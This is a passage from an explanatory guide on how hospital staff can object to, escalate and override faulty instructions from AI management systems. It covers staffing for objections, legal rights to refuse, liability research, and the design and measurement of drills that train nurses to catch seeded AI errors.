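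Protection for people who object should be specific. An employer can promise not to discipline anyone for an honest objection, even a mistaken one, and count time when work is on hold as time worked. If an AI manager also sets shifts or rates performance, the employer should keep objections out of the data the system uses for those decisions. Otherwise the system may treat a worker who stops to check instructions as slow and give her fewer hours, even though no human manager decided to punish her.

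### How many people the route needs

The number of people needed to answer objections depends on how many arrive and how long each one takes. Suppose a hospital's system issues 1,000 instructions in a ten-hour day. With the objection rates from the earlier example, staff would raise 63 objections before the first course, or 6.3 an hour. If a pharmacist needs six minutes for each, she will spend 63% of the day answering them.

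That seems to leave plenty of slack, but calls do not arrive at even intervals. For one person, a standard formula from queueing theory gives:

*average wait = handling time × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)*

The formula assumes that calls arrive at random and vary in length. The average wait here is about 10 minutes, but it would be 54 minutes if she were busy 90% of the time. The table uses the same assumptions for larger teams.

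| | Objections an hour | Average wait with one pharmacist | With two | With three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 6.3 | 10 minutes | 40 seconds | 4 seconds |
| After the course | 16.3 | Keeps growing | 12 minutes | 75 seconds |
| After a better course | 6.5 | 11 minutes | 43 seconds | 5 seconds |

The first course would require the hospital to hire a second pharmacist to keep waits close to what they were before. The better course catches as many errors and needs almost no extra staff.

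These are averages over a whole day. Nurses give many drugs at set times, so a hospital might receive a third of its calls in the hour before the evening round. It should therefore plan for its busiest hour. A second pharmacist could do other work between calls, as long as she can interrupt it.

### When the queue overflows

With one pharmacist and 16.3 objections an hour, the queue grows by about six calls every hour. By the end of the day, 63 people are waiting, and the last of them would wait more than six hours. Long before then, the pharmacist will probably start approving instructions after a glance at the screen. When nurses notice this, some will stop calling.

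The most dangerous response is to let the default change without saying so. If people start treating an unanswered objection as permission to go ahead, the escalation route fails when the system is making the most mistakes. A hospital should decide in advance what happens when waits exceed the limit. The pharmacist could first review the instructions that could do the most harm, and call in the deputy. If that is not enough, the hospital could pause the type of instruction causing the most objections and return to its manual procedure.

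A sudden rise in objections is also evidence about the system. If staff normally raise an average of 6.3 objections an hour, at random times, 15 or more in one hour would happen by chance only about once in 450 hours, so the hospital could set an alarm at 15. The cause might be a faulty update, in which case one correction would answer most of the calls, or a rumour about the software. Someone should look for a common cause before answering the calls one by one.

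In quieter weeks, the hospital can shorten the queue by studying the groundless objections. If many are about the same unusual but correct dose, a line on the screen explaining it would save the nurses and the pharmacist time.

### Rights to override and refuse

Some employees have a legal right to override an AI system or refuse its instructions, but most of these rights are narrower than the escalation route above.

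Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that overseers can disregard or reverse an output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Many systems for managing workers count as high-risk, including those that allocate tasks according to individual behaviour or personal traits, but a scanner that only sends each packer to the nearest shelf may not.

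The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for systems that manage workers, so employers should check the current date before relying on either article. The duties concern the people an employer assigns to oversee the system, who do not automatically include a packer who receives its instructions.

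The EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers companies such as delivery apps, goes further. Article 10 requires these companies to have enough staff to oversee their automated systems and to give those staff the authority to override decisions. It also protects the staff from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing so. naviHealth's employees would have needed similar protection if the allegations are true. Article 11 gives couriers and other platform workers the right to request a human review of certain decisions, such as an account suspension, and to receive a written reply within two weeks. But Article 10's special protection for overseers does not extend to a courier who refuses a job.

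Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A worker's rights in practice depend on what their country has enacted, so a trainer should check national law before telling workers they have this protection.

Rights to refuse dangerous work are older and do not depend on whether the instruction came from software:

- **United States.** A federal safety regulation protects an employee who refuses in good faith because of a real danger of death or serious injury. A reasonable person would have to agree about the danger, there must be too little time to get an inspection, and the employee must have asked the employer to fix the problem where possible. An employee who suffers retaliation generally has only 30 days to complain to the federal safety agency.
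- **Canada.** Under the Canada Labour Code, which covers federally regulated employers such as banks and airlines, employees can refuse work that they have reasonable cause to believe is dangerous to themselves or another employee. The employer must investigate, and an unresolved dispute can go to a workplace committee and then to the government. Provinces have similar laws for other employers.
- **United Kingdom.** The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who leave or refuse to return to a place where they reasonably believe there is serious and imminent danger that they cannot avert. It also protects those who take appropriate steps to protect themselves or other people.

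These laws would help a warehouse worker whom a system tells to reach into a running machine. They would be less useful to Dunne, because the danger was to a patient and the American and Canadian rules concern danger to employees. The British rule about protecting other people is broader, though the danger must still be serious and imminent. None of the three gives employees a general right to refuse an instruction because it is inefficient, unfair or based on a wrong fact.

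Designers of AI managers should also copy the Canadian law's rule on reassigning refused work. While the government investigates a refusal, the employer may not give the task to someone else without telling that person about the refusal and the reasons for it. Without such a rule, scheduling software could offer a declined job to the next worker within seconds, without mentioning the refusal, and continue until it finds someone who does not see the danger.

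American nurses' unions have sought a right to override technology that endangers patients. California's Assembly Bill 858, introduced in 2021, would have let hospital workers who provide direct care override health technology when their professional judgement favoured it, and would have banned retaliation against them. The bill did not become law, but a hospital can adopt the same rule as its own policy.

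### Liability for following and for overriding

Courts generally judge negligence by what a reasonable person in the same job would have done, so an employee can be negligent for following a wrong instruction or for overriding a correct one. In American and British law, the employer is usually liable for an employee's negligence at work, so a patient injured by a negligent nurse will often sue the hospital, but the nurse can still lose her job or her licence.

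The supplier may be liable too. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim for a defect without proving that the supplier was careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that people may judge someone more harshly for overriding an AI system than for obeying it. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose patient was harmed after an AI system advised on treatment. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for following advice to give standard treatment than for rejecting it. When the AI system recommended an unusual treatment, a doctor who rejected the advice and gave the standard treatment gained no similar advantage.

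Bernstein and colleagues (2025) found a related effect in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. Participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, but about 73% of participants sided with the patient if an AI system had detected the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too.

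Both studies used short written cases, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the evidence. The participants also knew that the patient had been harmed, which can make a decision look worse than it did at the time. Still, an employee could reasonably conclude from these results that complying is safer for her than overriding, even when overriding is better for the patient.

Escalating reduces this risk because the employee no longer makes the final decision alone. A short note made at the time also helps. Dunne's might read, "System dose 140 mg. Weight today 62 kg, so 60 mg by protocol. Held dose and called pharmacist 5.40 p.m." If the scales had turned out to be faulty, the note would still show that she had a specific reason to wait and had asked the right person to check.

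## Running the training and measuring whether it works

Once nurses have someone to call about a doubtful instruction, a hospital can train them to recognise when to call. Guidance on clinical AI usually asks for human oversight but rarely explains how to tell whether it works, as *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out, so the training needs a test built in. The example here is an invented ward of 40 nurses who receive medication and task instructions from an AI system. Its programme has five steps:

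1. List the failures that the system has shown.
2. Sort them by whether a nurse should stop, ask or proceed.
3. Teach the cue that gives each failure away.
4. Rehearse the objection.
5. Run drills that mix seeded errors with right instructions, and give feedback on both.

### Failures and cues

A pharmacist and a senior nurse check a random sample of 5,000 past instructions against patients' records. They can't rely on complaints, which leave out every error the nurses missed. They find 100 errors, a rate of 2%.

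| Failure | Number found | Cue | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose for the patient's weight or kidney function | 22 | The dose doesn't fit the dosing card and today's chart | Stop |
| Instruction meant for another patient | 9 | The chart has no matching prescription | Stop |
| Allergy that the system failed to flag | 6 | The drug is on the patient's allergy list | Stop |
| Order that only a doctor may give | 4 | It changes a prescription and names no doctor | Stop |
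| Dose or task missing from the list | 14 | The chart shows something due that the list lacks | Ask |
| Task based on an old fact, such as a cancelled scan | 21 | The chart has a newer entry | Ask |
| Inefficient order of tasks | 24 | None needed | Proceed |

"Stop" means pausing the step and following the protocol for objecting, which escalates to a named person if the system can't settle the matter. An order that only a doctor may give goes straight to a doctor. "Ask" means giving the system the fact it lacks, and calling someone if the reply doesn't fit the chart or a missing dose is nearly due. "Proceed" means continuing and mentioning the problem at the end of the shift.

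The pharmacist and nurse sort the failures by harm rather than frequency. They found only six missed allergies, but a missed allergy could kill a patient. A badly ordered task list wastes a few minutes, and calling a pharmacist about it would take longer than that.

Teaching the cues takes about an hour. If the system omits a task, nurses see nothing on the screen to question, so they practise making their own list from the chart at the start of a shift and comparing it with the system's list.

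Nurses then rehearse objections aloud with the pharmacists who will take their calls. Some pharmacists have instructions on a card to brush off the first objection, because many people give up at that point. Others have a fact that proves the nurse wrong, so nurses also practise accepting an answer and giving the dose.

### Planting errors safely

Many airports plant fake threats in their screeners' daily work using a system called threat image projection. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, studied four years of its use at a European airport. The software added stored X-ray images of weapons and bombs to about 2.9% of the bags on screen. When a screener pressed a button to report a threat, the software immediately showed whether it had added one. If it had, the screener examined the bag again without the added image.

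A ward shouldn't plant wrong doses in live work. Unlike a planted image of a bomb, a planted dose could cause harm, because a nurse might give it before the software withdraws it. The ward therefore runs its drills on a training copy of the system, with invented patients and no connection to real records or the drug cabinet. Practice calls go to a separate number so that they don't delay real ones. Because drills never appear in live work, nurses have no reason to dismiss an error on the ward as a drill.

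The trainer interrupts nurses with calls and questions about as often as on a normal shift on the ward. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a study of 4,554 employees who received fake scam emails, linked falling for the emails more to inattention than to ignorance.

The main test has 100 instructions, 20 of which contain errors that call for stopping or asking: four wrong doses, four missed allergies and three of each other type. The other 80 are correct or merely inefficient, and the nurse should carry them out. A nurse who objects to everything catches all 20 errors but raises 80 false objections. Some of the correct instructions should look odd, such as a high dose for a very heavy patient, so that nurses learn to check unusual instructions instead of rejecting them.

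Missed allergies were only 6% of the errors in the audit but make up a fifth of the seeded errors. This is because practice may help mainly with the kinds of error people practise on, as in the Berlin experiments. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to search for a rare T or O among similar letters. When they planted extra examples of only one letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a later experiment suggested that planted letters drew students' attention to similar shapes without making them search more thoroughly.

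During the course, the trainer gives feedback after every item. If the nurse missed an error or objected to a correct instruction, the trainer shows her the line in the chart that would have exposed the error or settled her doubt.

### Why drills overestimate the catch rate

One in five test items is wrong, compared with one in 50 on the ward. People miss more errors when errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people searched for a target that appeared in either 50% or 1% of trials. They missed 7% of the common targets and 30% of the rare ones.

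*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 29 publications on this effect. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one (their criterion rose), but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies found larger shifts in criterion, so the average shift may be an overestimate.

Suppose a nurse catches 80% of the errors in the test and objects to 5% of the correct instructions. When she returns to the ward, she expects instructions to be correct, so her criterion for objecting rises. If it rises by half a standard deviation, she will catch only 63% of errors and object to 1.6% of correct instructions, even though she has forgotten nothing from the course.

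The ward therefore adds a second kind of drill, with 50 items and an average of one error. The number of errors varies from none to three, so a nurse who has found one can't assume that the remaining items are safe.

Feedback can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies where people learned after each item whether they had been right, perhaps because so much of the feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. The trainer could save feedback in the low-rate drill for the end, although the evidence on delayed feedback comes from a single publication.

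The mix of items that come with feedback also affects the errors people make. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, had 290 people look for cancerous blood cells on a medical labelling app. People received no feedback on the cells they had to label, a fifth of which were cancerous, but did receive it on other images mixed in among them. When half of those other images showed cancerous cells, instead of a fifth, people missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms.

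A trainer could apply this by starting a low-rate drill with a few errors and immediate feedback. It is uncertain whether that would also increase false objections. Planted targets did not raise false alarms in the experiments by Becker and colleagues, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study in which bursts of frequent targets raised them.

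Planting errors also doesn't replace a check by a second person. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets was no better for detection than having two people screen. The ward should keep an independent check by a second nurse for its most dangerous drugs.

### Judging the ward before the nurse

A nurse who catches 14 of the 20 seeded errors scores 70%, but the 95% confidence interval for her true catch rate runs from about 48% to 85%. With a range that wide, she could be among the ward's best or worst nurses at catching errors. If all 40 nurses had a true catch rate of 80%, about eight of them would still score 14 or lower by chance. If those eight took another course, their scores would probably improve even if it taught them nothing, because their bad luck would be unlikely to repeat.

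The ward's combined score is much more informative. If the nurses catch 560 of 800 seeded errors, the interval is about 67% to 73%. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because some errors are harder than others, so the trainer should give nurses different sets of errors.

The airport data show how long it can take to judge one person. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people instead of chance. They recommend at least 0.7 for a first impression and at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for someone. On average, it took 125 planted images per screener to reach 0.7, 214 to reach 0.8 and 481 to reach 0.9. A standard formula predicts the reliability of a longer or shorter test:

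*new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

Here *r* is the original reliability and *k* is the new length divided by the old. If nurses varied as much as the screeners did, a test with 20 errors instead of 125 would have a reliability of about 0.27, so nearly three-quarters of the variation in their scores would be noise. A nurse who took the main test once a year and saw six more errors a year in the shorter drills would need over eight years to reach 214 errors, and the hospital would probably have replaced the AI system by then.

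Tests also become less informative as people improve. When the screeners' average score rose to around 90%, their scores differed less, and it took about twice as many images to distinguish stronger screeners from weaker ones as at the start. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images at that point. A ward can likewise replace the easiest errors in its tests.

Screeners who scored higher on planted threat images also found more real prohibited items in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry the items through the checkpoint. Overall, screeners found 79% of these items, a lower rate than for planted images. A ward's drill results are therefore better for comparing groups and tracking changes than for predicting how many real errors nurses will catch.

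The ward passes the main test only if it meets two conditions:

- Nurses catch at least 80% of the errors overall, and at least 80% of each type that calls for stopping.
- They object to no more than 5% of the right instructions.

Another hospital might choose different figures, depending on how much harm an error can do and how many calls its pharmacists can answer. An objection counts as a catch only if the nurse identifies the fact that conflicts with the instruction.

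The trainer offers extra practice to any nurse who catches ten or fewer of the 20 errors, or who raises ten or more false objections. A nurse who catches 80% of errors in the long run would score that low only about once in 400 tests, and one whose long-run false objection rate is 5% would raise that many less than 1% of the time. However, about four in ten nurses who catch only half of errors in the long run would still catch more than ten on the test. This is a reason to keep all nurses practising and to leave drill scores out of decisions about pay or discipline.

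### What phishing drills suggest

A pass mark doesn't show that the course helped, because the nurses might have passed without it. But they might also have started from a low level. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

Evidence from phishing drills, in which an employer sends its staff fake scam emails and shows a training page to those who click, shows why a comparison group matters. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reported a trial covering 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. Over eight months, the hospital used ten different emails. Employees who clicked saw one of four kinds of training page or, in the control group, an ordinary error page.

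Hospital employees who took phishing training clicked on test emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email made far more difference. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. If the hospital had sent the vacation email before the training and the password email afterwards, the click rate would have fallen by about 29 points, and without a control group the hospital might have credited the training.

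The ward can measure the course's effect by choosing 20 of the 40 nurses at random to take it first, then giving all 40 the same test before the other 20 start. Suppose the trained nurses catch 80% of errors and the others catch 60%. If nurses' true catch rates typically differ from the average by about 15 points, the margin of error on that 20-point gap is about 11 points either way. The comparison could detect a large benefit but not a five-point one. Trained nurses may also pass on what they learned to the others, which would make the course look less effective.

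The training in the hospital trial had such a small effect partly because few people took it in. Only those who clicked received any, and over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fall for a later email than those who left theirs unfinished, although people who finish such exercises may be more careful anyway. By contrast, the ward's programme gives every nurse, including those who caught the errors, time away from patients to practise.

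In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed more than 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that training pages could make them more susceptible to phishing. But employees' reports of suspicious emails let the company detect new attacks quickly. A ward could benefit similarly by telling all its nurses about a new kind of error on the day one of them catches it.

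People who fail drills repeatedly may be more prone to such mistakes to begin with, rather than failing to learn from them. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university staff. Those who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't. Most of that gap came from lasting differences between people. The researchers estimated that clicking and seeing the training page itself raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

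That increase almost disappeared after pages that combined an emotional appeal or a simple rule of thumb with a clear request to report suspicious emails. It was slightly larger after pages that marked the email's warning signs. Each page went with a particular email, so the emails may explain some of the difference. Still, feedback to a nurse should probably end with what to do next time, such as "hold the dose and call the pharmacist". A nurse who repeatedly misses errors in tests may need a barcode check instead of another lesson.

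### When to repeat the training

The closest evidence on how long the training's effects might last comes from courses in resuscitation and teamwork. *Effect of repeat refresher courses on neonatal resuscitation skill decay* found that students' average score on a practical examination fell from 16.3 to 14.8 within two months. According to *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, skills in emergency airway management and defibrillation decline between four and six months after training.

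Communication skills may fade sooner than clinical knowledge. *Use of simulation training to teach the ABCDE primary assessment* tested Dutch doctors three to four months after a course on assessing seriously ill patients. The doctors had kept most of what they learned, but most of the skills that declined were ones that crew resource management teaches. They may, for example, have stopped thinking aloud. In *Effectiveness of an Immersive Virtual Reality Simulation Speak-Up Training Program*, new nurses still had better attitudes to collaboration six weeks after practising the two-challenge rule and CUS, but their gains in clear communication were short-term.

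Short, frequent sessions seem to work better than an annual course. *Effect of low-dose, high-frequency advanced life support training versus annual full-day training* reports a randomised trial in which staff who had short sessions through the year did better in a simulated resuscitation at 12 months than those who had one full day, with the largest gain in non-technical skills. *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education* also found that spaced practice helped people keep their skills, although many of the studies it reviewed were short and several had a high risk of bias. In the phishing trial, Ho and colleagues found no link between how recently employees had taken their annual security course and whether they clicked.

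The ward therefore runs its 50-item drill every two months, and each nurse makes one spoken objection during it. At 30 seconds an item, a round takes about 17 hours of nursing time across the ward. Three rounds contain about 120 seeded errors, enough to estimate the group's catch rate to within seven to nine percentage points. If the rate holds steady, the ward can try a longer gap between rounds.

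### After a model update

An update to the AI system can immediately make the training out of date. In the earlier example of a warning sign, nurses were right to hold all 42 unusual doses because 12 of them were wrong. Suppose an update fixes most of these errors, so that 31 instructions in 1,000 call for an unusual dose and only one of those is wrong. Nurses who still follow the old rule will raise 30 false objections for every error they catch. The new version might also confuse two drugs with similar names and call for a normal dose of the wrong one. Nurses following the old rule would miss that error.

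The hospital should therefore ask the supplier for notice of updates and a test copy. A pharmacist can run old cases through the new version and check the results against patients' records. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a failure:

*number of instructions to check ≈ 3 ÷ failure rate*

A failure that affects one instruction in 100 takes about 300 checks to find, and one that affects one in 1,000 takes about 3,000. Few hospitals could do that many before going live, so some new failures will first appear on the ward. For the first few weeks, nurses should check every high-risk drug against the prescription and the chart, even if they see no familiar warning sign.

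The trainer then rewrites the cues, replaces seeded errors that the new version no longer makes, and runs the main test again. Old errors that could still be fatal should stay in the drills for a while, because an update may have made them rarer without removing them. A new source of patient data, a new drug protocol, or a serious error that nobody caught should prompt the same review.

### Signs of failure on the ward

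Suppose the system gives the ward 400 instructions a day, eight of them wrong. Nurses performing at the pass mark would raise about 26 objections a day, and the pharmacist would uphold six. If they became more reluctant to object, like the nurse who returns to the ward in the earlier example, they would raise about 11, of which five would be right. Daily counts far outside this range need an explanation.

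If the nurses raise no objections, the system may have improved, or they may have stopped checking or calling. The pharmacist can check whether the system has improved by auditing 500 recent instructions. At the old error rate, about ten would be wrong, so finding none would be good evidence of improvement. If the pharmacist finds about ten errors that nobody reported, someone should ask the nurses why before booking more training. They may have noticed the errors but given up reporting them because nobody answered the phone.

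A sudden rise in objections may come from a faulty update, an out-of-date cue or a recent drill that made nurses too suspicious. The share of objections that the pharmacist upholds helps distinguish these causes. If that share stays the same or rises, the system is probably making more errors. If it falls sharply, the cue or the drill is more likely to be the cause.

If the pharmacist rejects every objection, the nurses may be objecting without evidence, the pharmacist may be confirming instructions from the same screen they came from, or both. If a quarter of objections are normally right, 20 rejections in a row would happen by chance only about three times in 1,000. A second pharmacist should recheck some of the rejected objections against other records. If the pharmacist upholds almost every objection, nurses may be objecting only when they are certain and letting doubtful instructions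 through.

The monthly audit can also measure the catch rate on real errors, which no drill can do. The pharmacist counts the wrong instructions in the sample and how many of them nurses had already reported. If nurses had reported five out of ten in one month, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would be 24% to 76%. With 30 out of 60 over six months, it would narrow to 38% to 62%.
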